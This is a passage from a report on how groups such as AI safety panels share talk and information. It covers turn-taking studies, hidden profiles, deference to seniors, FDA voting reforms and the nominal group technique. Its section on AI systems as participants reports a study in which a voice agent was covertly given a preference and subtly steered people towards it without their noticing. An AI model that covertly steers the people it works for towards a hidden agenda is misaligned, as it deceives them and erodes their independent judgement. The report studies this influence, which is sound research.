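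Bates and Gupta ran three of the independent studies, with 312 people in all. They found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking, emotion-reading and the share of women had no significant relationship with group scores.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, followed the original method closely with 85 Australian university students in 29 groups. They gave each member a lapel microphone and counted turns from the transcripts. Groups with less even turn-taking tended to have higher total scores, the opposite of the original result, but the correlation between the standard deviation of turns and total score was only +0.19 and not statistically significant (P = 0.33). The data also fitted two factors better than one, with the first resembling reasoning ability and the second vocabulary. Turn-taking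 was almost unrelated to either.

Rowe and colleagues chose their sample of 29 groups to detect a correlation of 0.52, the one between *c* and the final task in the original study. A sample that small had only about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.41, so their result alone is weak evidence against an effect of turn-taking. It is harder to dismiss when compared with the original. If Woolley and colleagues did measure turns in about 40 groups, the gap between their −0.41 and the later study's +0.19 is larger than chance would readily produce (P of about 0.015). The two studies probably differ in some way that affected the results.

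One possible explanation is the measure itself, the standard deviation of turns, which grows with the total amount of talk. This standard deviation varied widely across the Australian groups, with an average of 28 turns and a spread of 26. One task was a brainstorm that earned a point for every new idea, so groups that talked more could have had both higher scores and higher standard deviations, which would hide any harm from unequal shares of talk. A Gini coefficient or an effective number of speakers would have avoided this problem.

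In the Australian groups, members did feel less cohesion (r = −0.57) and tended to be less satisfied (r = −0.45) when turns were more uneven, as measured by their standard deviation. *AI-Augmented Co-Design in Healthcare* similarly reports that, among teams designing health services, balanced turns went with a better experience of working together, while the number of turns had essentially no relation to how experts judged a team's output. That comparison covers only six teams, so it adds very little evidence. Still, groups may want a fair hearing and acceptance as well as accuracy, and equal talk could serve those separate aims even if it does nothing for the answer.

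*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the study most likely to be quoted in reply. It combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of that factor was group collaboration process, which mattered about twice as much as individual skill. Collaboration process is a much broader category than turn-taking. A group can collaborate well by giving each job to the person who does it best, and that may require very unequal talk. Rowe and colleagues point out that the 22 studies all came from the original research programme and used its online test battery, and that Riedl and colleagues left out other published tests. The paper is good evidence that how people work together matters, but much weaker evidence that counting turns measures how they work together.

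### Pairs, puzzles and open questions

Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, studied pairs working on problems with a single correct answer. They expected intelligence and confidence to predict how well a pair did, and equal turn-taking to add nothing to the prediction. The paper's full title lists cognitive ability, confidence and "a pinch of social sensitivity" as ingredients, but not turn-taking.

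Studies of pairs are poorly suited to detecting an effect of the number of turns, however. In a conversation between two people, a turn usually ends when the other person starts to speak, so both take about the same number of turns and only the length of the turns can vary much. Pairs also cannot reproduce a common pattern in committees, where two confident members talk to each other while five colleagues listen. Results from pairs are therefore weak evidence about a panel of seven.

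The type of question may matter as much as the size of the group. On a puzzle with a demonstrable answer, a member who has solved it can often convince the others in a sentence, so it hardly matters who talked most beforehand. Blanchard and colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and others, which found that a single factor underlies group performance only on well-structured tasks of this kind. On open tasks, which have several possible solutions, group performance depends on several separate abilities.

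AI safety panels mostly face open questions. The closest task in these experiments is the Moon Landing Exercise, which Rowe and colleagues gave their groups at the end. Each group ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to a stranded space crew, and scored points for agreeing with an expert ranking. Neither a group's total score on the earlier tests nor either of the two factors predicted its result (all correlations were 0.11 or less). If scores on short tests do not predict results on a ranking exercise in the same session, a link between equal turns and those scores would be weak support for equalising talk on a panel that ranks AI risks.

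Who speaks after whom may also be a better thing to measure than total talk time. In *Discovering Where We Excel*, Haan, Riedl and Woolley (2022) define inclusive turn-taking as different members speaking one after another, and exclusive turn-taking as individuals monopolising the turns. If three members trade remarks for half an hour and the other four do the same for the next half hour, everyone could end with a fairly similar total, about 10 minutes each for the three and 7.5 for the four, although the two groups never talked to each other. Haan and colleagues argue that inclusive turn-taking improves performance by helping a team use its members' skills, an account they tested with 150 participants. This account would predict a better attack estimate if the person who ran the safeguard tests gets drawn in, but no benefit from hearing more from somebody with nothing to add.

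### What happens when someone equalises the talk

We can't tell from the correlations above whether making members talk more equally would help a group do better. There are several ways to do this.

Researchers have built badges, worn around the neck, that detect speech and show on every member's phone how much each person has spoken. These displays are inexpensive, and people are free to ignore them. They can give a quiet member a reason to speak, but not something useful to say. If talking earns people a reputation for leadership, a display could also encourage them to speak just to fill their share of the time.

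Such displays would also have to overcome habits that form early. Zhu and colleagues built a profile of each series of meetings from how its members talked and what was on the agenda. Using only the profile of a series' first meeting, they could pick that series out of ten candidates 29% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They also found that 39% of the stable differences in how unequally members shared airtime were specific to the series and could not be predicted from its subject or from how the same people behaved in other meetings. So replacing the talkative member may not fix the pattern, and the first few meetings of a new panel are probably the best time to set one. Zhu and colleagues also warn against using such measurements to monitor or rank teams, which is tempting in a company that already records its meetings.

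A round is simpler. The chair asks each person to speak in turn, and nobody speaks twice until everyone has spoken once. This guarantees everyone, including the tester, a turn, but does not limit its length. It also does not equalise influence, since people who speak early can sway those who follow. A strict time limit could do harm if the tester needs ten minutes to explain the flaw in the safeguards, because one seventh of a half-hour meeting is only about four minutes.

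A group's decision rule can change who talks, even if nobody moderates the discussion. In a 2012 experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, groups of five discussed how to redistribute income and decided either by majority or unanimously. Women generally spoke less than men, but requiring unanimity removed the gap in groups with few women, and majority rule removed it in groups with many. A plausible reason for the first result is that people have more reason to listen to a minority that has a veto. A unanimity rule might likewise encourage a lone dissenter to speak on a panel deciding whether to release or delay an AI system.

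The unanimity rule also gives power to anyone who refuses to change position. In DeGroot's model, a member gains influence by giving less weight to others' opinions, and a veto makes this stubbornness even more effective. Unanimity can therefore equalise talk time while concentrating influence. Disputes about redistributing income can't show whether unanimity makes answers more accurate, because they have no correct answer.

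### When advantaged speakers talk more but do not prevail

People who talk more do not always have more influence. In May 2021 about 600 young Americans, mostly students, joined an online event called Shaping Our Future. They discussed electoral reform, a climate jobs programme and economic inequality in groups of about ten, with 60 groups on the first day and 56 on the second. Software moderated the discussions, and participants pressed a button to ask to speak.

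Talk was still very uneven. On the first day the average participant spoke for 208 seconds, with a standard deviation of 203, and 61 of 589 people never spoke. In a group of ten, that spread is about as unequal as five people speaking for the same amount of time and the other five staying silent. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants and those with more education also spoke longer. No groups met without the software, so these figures do not show whether it reduced the inequality.

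Opinions did not consistently move towards those of the people who talked more. Under eleven definitions of "advantaged", combining sex, race and education, a group's average view on a topic moved towards the view its advantaged members held beforehand in 48 to 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ten of the eleven figures were above 50%, so advantaged members may have had a slight pull, but they came nowhere near dominating. Disagreement with the most vocal quarter of a group significantly predicted people's later opinions on only two of eight topics, and the others moved towards the vocal members on only one of those.

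This is useful evidence against assuming that the people who talk most get their way, but it is a limited guide to expert panels. The participants were strangers whose careers were not at stake. They had also read briefing material and questioned experts between discussions, so they could rely on sources other than each other. Because they were giving opinions on policy, the event could not show whether anyone became more accurate.

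### Automated moderators

Software can now do some of what a human chair does, such as inviting a silent member to speak or asking a group to consider an argument it has skipped. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes chatbots that moderate text discussions to encourage structure and equal participation. It also reports an experiment by Alsobay and others in which groups shared more information when a language model facilitated, with no effect on cohesion. In another, by Lee and others, a language model played devil's advocate against the majority view, which reduced groupthink and improved the group's decisions.

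Sharing more information is a step towards accuracy, but a group can still weigh that information badly. The devil's advocate result concerns decisions directly, and that system worked by changing what people argued about, not how evenly they talked. A company that wants to use an AI moderator in risk reviews would need to check separately how evenly people talked and how close their estimates came to the eventual results.

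A moderator is also at the centre of the conversation, and it can produce what Zhu and colleagues call a centralised floor while speaking very little. If it chooses who speaks next, summarises the disagreement and decides when a topic is finished, its errors can shape the result even if it never states a view. A talk-time display would miss this influence and show the moderator as the quietest participant.

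### AI systems as dominant participants

Other systems join the discussion as members. Johnson and colleagues studied one such system with 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners. Each pair held three video discussions of 12 to 15 minutes with Lisa, a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They discussed signature pizzas for a school, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers gave each person a starting preference. They also gave Lisa a preference to promote subtly, without telling the participants.

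Lisa's role varied between discussions. In one version, it took part alongside the others and could speak when there was a pause. In another, it joined only when someone invited it. In a third, it was absent from the shared room, but each person could consult it in a private one.

Lisa's turns were short because the system normally gave it up to five seconds to speak, and it stopped if a person started talking. It still supplied many of the new ideas, facts and suggestions, both at the table and in the private rooms, while the two people mostly combined and developed them. Pairs who already agreed with each other often asked Lisa for a final check, which gave it another chance to argue for its own preference. When Lisa waited at the edge, the pairs often came up with their own ideas first, and Lisa then reworked them. But many pairs invited it in sooner than they had planned because its raised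 hand made them curious, and most of them then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion.

The private rooms were the most troubling version. People tended to arrive with a specific question and accept an answer that seemed to agree with them. When one participant asked about cooking as a way of creating kinship, Lisa praised the idea and then steered it towards tracing ingredients around the world, which suited its hidden preference for teaching students to see humanity as one interconnected group. Another pair had agreed to focus the course on cultural experiences, but came back from their separate rooms talking about trade. At the table, people noticed Lisa's slant and pushed back together, though some said they were more polite to it because their partner was watching.

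Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced their decisions did not differ significantly between the three versions. So asking panel members whether an AI system swayed them may not be a reliable check.

Lisa also tended to side with whichever person had the stronger view, because that person's arguments took up more of the conversation it was responding to. An AI participant can therefore amplify a person who is already dominant. In several pairs, the favoured person noticed this and deliberately supported their partner's ideas. Friends may do this more readily than a senior researcher who is sure of being right.

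The study was small, had no discussions without Lisa for comparison, and asked questions that have no correct answers. It shows ways influence can spread, but not how much accuracy a group loses. It also used a model that is now old. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Asking for money is a different task from arguing about attack rates with six specialists, whose own knowledge helps them resist persuasion. On questions outside their specialism, though, they are more like ordinary members of the public.

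If all seven panel members privately ask the same AI system about the safeguards before the meeting, and it underestimates the attack rate, the seven estimates they write down may share its error. Their turns in the meeting could then be equal, with an effective number of speakers of 7, even though much of what they said came from the AI system.

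## Seniority, deference and silence

A senior person can dominate a meeting while saying very little. Suppose the senior member of the seven-person panel opens by remarking that the safeguards look solid, then stays quiet for an hour. Two colleagues who had written down estimates of 45% and 55% say "maybe 30", and the person who ran the tests decides not to bring up the flaw. The discussion would look well balanced if measured by talk time. Even if the senior member had said nothing, the others might have guessed that view from past decisions or the scheduled launch date.

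Senior people often don't notice how much weight their words carry with those who have less power. In a New York Times essay, a psychologist who studies power calls this the "power amplification effect" and describes a colleague called Gail arriving "with great trepidation" for what turned out to be a chat about small changes to a research project.

### Three reasons for keeping quiet

Some people keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask* reports on a discussion of drug advisory committees in which one panellist, Tunis, recalled the early days when Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, sought expert advice. Experts would say privately that they were worried about the evidence for a drug, but almost none would say so at a public microphone. The organisers eventually replaced the voting questions with ratings. Tunis thought this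 helped a great deal, because members were then assessing the evidence and not making the decision.

Other people keep quiet because they believe the senior person knows better. They may not feel silenced, because they have sincerely changed their minds, often rightly. This deference goes wrong when the senior person has real general expertise but the junior person knows a specific fact that the senior person doesn't.

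People also keep quiet because they assume everybody already knows what they know. The tester may assume the others have read the test log. This can happen even among friends of equal rank.

The three causes of silence look the same in a transcript, but they need different remedies. Promising that nobody will suffer for speaking up doesn't help a tester who thinks everyone already knows about the flaw. Asking everyone to list the facts that only they know would help that tester, but not someone who is afraid of the boss.

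### When each person's facts point the wrong way

A group needs its quiet members most when it faces a hidden profile, a problem whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Suppose three reviewers must recommend releasing a model or delaying it, based on eleven equally important facts. All three know the four facts that favour release, such as that the model passed the standard tests and that its predecessor caused no incidents. The other seven favour delay. All three reviewers know one of these, that the model's refusals weaken in long conversations, and each knows two that the others don't. One has found that attackers can get past the filter by splitting up a request, and that this takes no special skill. Another knows that outside testers had only two days and worked on an older version.

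| | Facts for release | Facts for delay |
|---|---|---|
| What each reviewer knows | 4 | 3 |
| What the three know together | 4 | 7 |

Suppose each reviewer knows four facts that favour release and three that weigh against it, but the group's combined facts weigh against release. If the reviewers vote without discussion, they will unanimously make the wrong choice. Stasser and Titus (1985), who used these numbers as an illustration in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that ordinary discussion often fails to correct the mistake. A fact that three people know is more likely to come up than one that only one person knows, and people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

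Suppose each reviewer in the example mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of the three mentions a shared fact is then 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. To end up favouring delay, a reviewer must hear at least two of the four unshared facts held by the other two. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 35%. If fear or deference halves the probability that people mention these unwelcome facts, the chance drops to 11%. If the probability instead doubles to 0.6, the chance rises to 82%.

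Stasser and Titus tested the idea with 228 students, in groups of four, who chose between three fictional candidates for student body president. A was the best candidate, with eight attractive qualities against four for each rival. When everyone read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, although the four members together had all the information. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Before the discussion, about 23% of their members had preferred A, so a group did no better than one member picked at random. The experimenters had warned the students that other members might have information they lacked.

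Initial preferences mostly determined the outcome. When three of the four members started with the same favourite, that candidate won in 24 of 25 groups. In the groups with divided information, discussion also led members to remember more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand. These groups had no leaders, so a hidden profile can lead a group to the wrong choice even without a dominant voice. A senior person who states a preference early makes the problem worse by giving the others another reason to drop the facts against it.

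Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups mentioned far more shared than unshared facts, a gap of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were about one-eighth as likely to find the best answer as groups whose members all had the full information. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups made better decisions when they brought up more unshared information, but spending more time on shared information did not help.

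Psychologists have estimated that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if every relevant fact came up, because people judge new facts in light of their initial preference. Unlike these students, an AI company's reviewers can circulate test results days before a meeting, which turns unshared facts into shared ones if people read them.

### Leaders who feel powerful

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) tested whether feeling powerful makes a leader harm the team. Some leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over somebody. Leaders in the comparison teams wrote nothing or wrote about a trip to the supermarket. Teams ran a simulated climb of Mount Everest in the first study, tried to solve a murder mystery whose decisive clues were spread among the members in the second, and picked a chief financial officer from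 three candidates in the third. The last two tasks were hidden profiles.

| | Everest climb | Murder mystery | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 106 in 20 teams | 144 in 48 teams | 152 in 38 teams |
| Leader's share of the talk, powerful leader | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Leader's share of the talk, ordinary leader | 19% | 33% | 24% |
| Result with powerful leader | 59% of goals | 25% of teams correct | 0% of teams correct |
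| Result with ordinary leader | 76% of goals | 75% of teams correct | 56% of teams correct |

The ordinary leaders spoke for close to an equal share of the time, which would have been 20, 33 and 25%. The murder-mystery results in the table come from the 24 teams in which one person wore a name tag reading "LEADER". In the other 24 teams, one person did the same writing task but had no title. Colleagues still rated those who had written about power as slightly more autocratic, but these people didn't talk much more, and their teams solved the mystery about as often as the comparison teams (62% and 55%). Tost and colleagues concluded that a domineering manner does damage only when others accept it, as they do from someone with a formal role.

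The hiring results in the table come from 18 teams. In the other 20, the leader's instructions included a reminder that "everyone has something unique to contribute in this task". Powerful leaders who read this spoke 28% of the time, and 60% of their teams chose the best candidate, compared with 50% of teams with ordinary leaders.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these results. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard dismissed Gino, one of the three researchers, after concluding that she had manipulated data in at least four studies. Gino denies misconduct. Data Colada, a blog run by behavioural scientists, published allegations in 2023 that concerned other papers. But Many Co-Authors, a website on which Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all three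 studies on powerful leaders. The site has not checked its contributors' answers.

The statistics are also a reason for caution. In the murder-mystery study, the four tests of whether the leader's title mattered gave P-values between 0.048 and 0.061, all very close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The test of whether the reminder protected hiring decisions gave 0.08. The talk shares are the members' own estimates, not recordings. A drop from 56% correct to none is also a remarkably large effect for a few sentences of writing. The reminder to leaders takes almost no effort, so a panel may as well use it, but there is little reason to expect improvements as large as these.

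### Why assertive people seem competent

People without a title can also gain influence that their knowledge doesn't justify. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, asked whether assertive people get their way by intimidating others or by looking capable. In one study, 68 graduate students in teams of four worked on a business task. In another, according to PsyBlog, groups were filmed competing to solve maths problems.

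Anderson and Kilduff found that team members, outside observers and research staff all rated assertive people as more competent, even after controlling for actual ability. Assertive people behaved in ways that signal competence, such as offering answers readily. On the maths problems, groups adopted the first answer anyone offered 94% of the time. Some of those answers were surely right, and sums are easy to check, so the groups were not necessarily deferring. A panel estimating attack rates cannot check a confident first figure so easily.

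In 2012 Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy found that people with a more confident posture and manner seemed more competent to their teammates and gained more influence, even when they were no more competent. So a panel's belief that a colleague knows better may rest partly on that colleague's manner.

### Who speaks first

A leader is often advised to speak last. This removes the leader's most direct way of swaying the group, although the others can still guess what the leader thinks. The experiments above support this advice only indirectly, since none of them compared leaders who spoke first with leaders who spoke last.

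Someone still has to speak first, and that person gains an advantage. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied transcripts from a panel that advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members spoke in the order they were seated, and in votes that were not unanimous, those who spoke later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority (P < 0.001). The most likely explanation is that early speakers persuade others and a majority forms around them. However, the P-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, and this is only one panel.

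Asking junior members to speak first would give them some of the advantage that seniors usually have, but they would also take a greater risk, because they wouldn't yet know whom they were contradicting. Speaking first does little for those who are afraid, since they may just offer the figure they expect the boss to like. Drawing the speaking order at random for each question spreads the advantage around but doesn't remove it.

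### Simultaneous voting at the FDA

Voting aloud in turn has a similar problem. Suppose seven panellists vote on whether a model is safe, and each independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly in private. If they vote at once, the majority is right 87% of the time. If they vote in turn and take earlier votes into account, a panellist who sees one side ahead by two votes should ignore their own assessment, because the two extra votes outweigh it. Everyone after that does the same, so the majority is right 83% of the time.

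This is a fairly small loss of accuracy, but the votes also become much less informative. In 58% of cases the first two panellists agree and the other five follow, producing a 7–0 result that is right 84% of the time. With simultaneous voting, a 7–0 result happens only 8% of the time, but it is right more than 99% of the time. An executive who sees a unanimous vote cannot tell whether it reflects seven opinions or two.

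The FDA's advisory committees, in which outside experts vote on questions about new drugs and devices, provided a natural experiment when the agency changed how their members voted. Members had mostly voted in turn. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures* reported that the agency proposed simultaneous votes so that members would not influence one another. The reform came in 2007, and Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* describes panellists that December finding small, calculator-like voting devices next to their microphones.

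Herding, which means following other people's votes instead of one's own judgment, is usually hard to measure because strong evidence also makes experts agree. The FDA's change from sequential to simultaneous voting helps to separate the two. Members who vote simultaneously cannot copy one another's votes, so any extra agreement under the old procedure points to herding. The model in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* has two types of panellist. One type votes yes whenever their own assessment of the drug is favourable enough, while the other also takes the earlier votes into account. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, drew on more than ten thousand votes under both procedures. Newham and Midjord estimated that around half of panellists were willing to vote against their private assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. The share of votes that people changed must be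 smaller, because a willing panellist who already agrees with the earlier votes has nothing to change.

Chan and Markou compared the two procedures using 17 years of records, including transcripts of more than 500 meetings. They concluded that simultaneous voting leads to better decisions, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*. As is common in studies of a single reform, other things may have changed at about the same time. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) places the reform amid controversies over committee members' conflicts of interest, so who sat on the committees, or how carefully they behaved, may also have changed.

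Urfalino and Costa also point out that the votes stayed public. Simultaneous voting stops members copying one another, but everyone can still see afterwards how each person voted, so a member who fears the consequences gains little protection. Simultaneous voting also doesn't undo what happened during the discussion. In Broniatowski and Magee's study, late speakers were more often in the minority even in meetings with simultaneous votes, although the evidence was weaker (P = 0.045, compared with 0.0058 for votes taken in turn). Canen (2024), who studied FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020, models committee members as hearing evidence together and deciding when to stop and vote. A chair who calls a vote before the tester has spoken can influence the result under any voting procedure.

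Simultaneous voting would not help the three reviewers with the hidden profile either, because their private assessments are all wrong in the same way. They need to pool their facts before they vote, and one way is to write them down in silence at the start.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is a member whose job is to argue against the option the group prefers, whatever they believe. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but their members had more personal conflict, which could make decisions harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related procedure, based on assigned advocacy, in *Information sampling and group decision making*. Their advocacy groups discussed more unshared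 facts than groups without any structure, but also more shared ones.

The case of the three reviewers shows a limit of this remedy. If one of them is assigned to argue for delay, that person can raise only the three facts for delay that they know. The other four facts come out only if the argument prompts the colleagues to mention them. Colleagues can also easily dismiss an appointed critic's objections, since they know that raising them is part of the job.

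Someone who really disagrees may be more useful than a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that a sincere minority stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, all seven groups that overcame the hidden profile had at least two members who favoured the best candidate from the start.

It is less clear whether disagreement helps when nobody starts with the right answer. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving half of each group information that favoured candidate B and the other half information that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, the right candidate, compared with 24% of groups whose information all favoured B, a difference small enough to be chance. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a benefit in 2006, when 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Groups that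 all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that disagreed chose correctly more often, even if nobody had preferred the right candidate, and more often still if somebody had. The later experiment probably deserves more weight because it used more groups.

PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and others, likewise lists disagreement as one thing that leads groups to share more of what only one member knows. Another is asking people to recall relevant information before the meeting, which addresses the assumption that everybody already knows it. A panel can find its real dissenters by collecting private views in advance. Letting the senior member choose who gets to disagree would be a mistake, because they could pick someone whose objections they find easy to answer.

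### A robot that ignores the senior doctor

Software can also be designed to encourage junior members to speak. Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, recruited 30 people from a Japanese university and its hospital and formed ten groups, each with one experienced doctor and two students or junior doctors. Earlier research had suggested that junior people tend to hand the floor back after a superior speaks and to withhold unwelcome news.

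Each group held three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine, such as how to explain it to reluctant patients. A child-like robot, 28 centimetres tall, sat on the table. In one discussion it turned towards whoever was speaking, and every minute it opened its arms towards the person who had spoken least and asked, "What do you think?" In another it did the same but ignored the senior doctor. In the third it did nothing. The order varied at random between groups.

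The senior doctors' speaking time differed across the three discussions (P = 0.026) and tended to be shortest when the robot ignored them. But when the team compared the discussions in pairs, it could not show which ones differed. Speaking time with the robot that ignored the doctors was not quite significantly different from speaking time with the even-handed robot (P = 0.053) or the motionless one (P = 0.089). The number of turns did not change significantly for anyone, which suggests that the doctors spoke as often but more briefly, perhaps because it is discouraging when a listener never turns towards you.

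The doctors' satisfaction did not differ significantly between versions, but with only ten groups the experiment could detect only large effects, so some doctors may still have resented the robot. Surprisingly, when the robot did nothing, junior members were less satisfied in groups that shared the speaking time more equally. The researchers suspect that speaking up without help was stressful, and one participant wrote that the robot's prompting made it easier to start talking.

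The researchers also had to program in advance who was senior. A company could do the same from its staff list, but the robot would then be limiting people by rank regardless of what they know, and the senior person may be the one who knows about a flaw. The questions had no correct answers, and the team did not measure the quality of the groups' proposals. The experiment therefore offers tentative evidence that a machine can shorten a senior person's speeches, but no evidence that this improves the group's judgment.

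## Judging alone before discussion with the nominal group technique

In the nominal group technique (NGT), members write down ideas in silence before anyone speaks. They then read the ideas out in turn, clarify them and vote privately. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the technique in 1968 and published an account of it in 1971. The group is "nominal" during the silent stage because members sit together but work separately.

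### The four stages

Suppose the panel of seven must now recommend which AI safety work its company should fund next. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) recommends at most seven people per group, although the studies it lists used two to fourteen. It also gives the longest times in this table.

| Stage | Usual time | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
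| Silent writing | 5–20 minutes | People adopting the first idea they hear |
| Round robin | Up to 30 minutes | A few members filling the whole list |
| Clarification | Up to 30 minutes | Votes on items that people have misunderstood |
| Private ranking and tally | Up to 10 minutes | People copying a senior colleague's vote |

The facilitator, who runs the session without taking a side, reads out the question, and the members write their answers without talking. The person who tested the safeguards can therefore record the flaw before the senior member says the safeguards look solid.

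In the round robin, each member reads out one idea per turn and the facilitator copies it onto a flip chart in the member's own words. Nobody discusses the ideas yet. Members may add ideas prompted by a colleague's, but they must wait for their turn. If a talkative member has twelve ideas and a quiet member has two, both of the quiet member's ideas are on the chart by the end of the second round. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) quotes Delbecq and his co-authors as saying that by the second or third round everyone has become "an achieved participant". The round robin is not anonymous, because everybody hears who contributes each idea.

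Clarification deals with what an item means, not its merit. *The Nominal Group Technique*, a short guide that adapts the originators' 1975 handbook, recommends having another member paraphrase each idea and not letting its author define it. This makes it harder for the author to turn a definition into a speech.

Finally, each member privately picks their top items, often five, and gives the most points to the most important one. The facilitator adds up the points and shows the group the totals for discussion.

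### Why silent writing produces more ideas

Osborn, who promoted brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal groups", the same number of people working alone, whose lists they combined, counting repeated ideas once. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block found that nominal groups of four produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

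Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own to find out why. Group members might coast because others will supply the ideas, or hold back for fear of what colleagues will think. The remaining possible cause was production blocking, the loss that occurs because only one person can speak at a time.

To test for blocking, they gave 60 students 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some sat round a table in groups of four and others worked alone. The rest were also in groups of four, but each person sat in a separate room with lights that showed when any of the four was speaking. Some of these had to wait until the lights were off before they spoke, as people wait for a pause in a meeting.

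| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Group around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, able to hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

People who had to wait to speak produced less than half as many ideas as people who could speak at any time, even when they couldn't hear the others. Each condition had only three sets of four students, so the exact figures are rough, but the difference was far too large to be chance.

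It is less clear why waiting does so much harm. Lack of time can't fully explain it, because talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so keeping one ready leaves less room for the next. They also suggested that someone working alone feels obliged to fill the time, while a group member can relax and let others talk. Writing ideas down helps with the first problem, and a silent stage in which everyone must write helps with the second.

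Coasting and fear of being judged had smaller effects. In an experiment with 48 schoolboys, nominal groups produced 84 ideas when each boy expected researchers to assess his output individually, and 65 when he expected them to pool it. Real groups produced 32 and 24. In another experiment, students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic, but only about 26 if they believed that judges were listening or that social psychology classes would watch a recording. An organiser who wants a long list might therefore do best to count each panel member's ideas without grading them.

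These experiments tested separate idea generation, not the whole technique, and none included a dominant member. They show that a group loses ideas when people have to wait to speak, no matter who is talking. Other researchers have compared the whole technique with ordinary meetings and the Delphi method.

### More ideas and better decisions

A longer list usually contains more good ideas. Diehl and Stroebe had an assistant rate the schoolboys' suggestions for originality and feasibility. Nominal groups produced 13 good ideas and real groups 3 with individual assessment, compared with about 6 and 2 with pooled assessment. The average rating did not differ significantly, so the nominal groups had more good ideas mostly because they had more ideas.

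The panel still has to recognise the good ideas. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A panel might write down an unusual way of supervising AI agents and then vote for another round of familiar tests. Sometimes that would be the right choice, but the extra ideas would not have affected the decision.

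In two laboratory experiments by Schooler, individuals searched more widely than groups when a problem was open or loosely defined, but only as widely when it was well defined. So the panel has more to gain from the silent writing stage when it asks what could go wrong with a model than when it checks a known list of requirements.

A long list also causes trouble in the vote. Suppose a panel of seven produces 40 items and each member ranks three. The ballots have only 21 places, so at least 19 items get no points, and an item could win with only two or three supporters. The obvious remedy is to combine similar items, but this gives a good deal of power to whoever combines them.

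### How merging two items can change the winner

Suppose the panel has cut its list to five items:

- biology tests, which check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon
- cyber tests, which check how well it can hack
- agent oversight, meaning supervision of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves
- incident reporting
- security of model weights, meaning protection against theft of the files that contain the trained model

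Each member gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. Three members rank biology tests first, then agent oversight, then cyber tests. Two rank cyber tests first, then agent oversight, then biology tests. The remaining two rank incident reporting first, then agent oversight, then security of model weights.

| Item | Points with five items | Points after merging the two kinds of test |
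|---|---|---|
| Agent oversight | 14 | 14 |
| Biology tests | 11 | 15 (as "capability tests") |
| Cyber tests | 9 | (merged with biology tests) |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 11 |
| Security of model weights | 2 | 2 |

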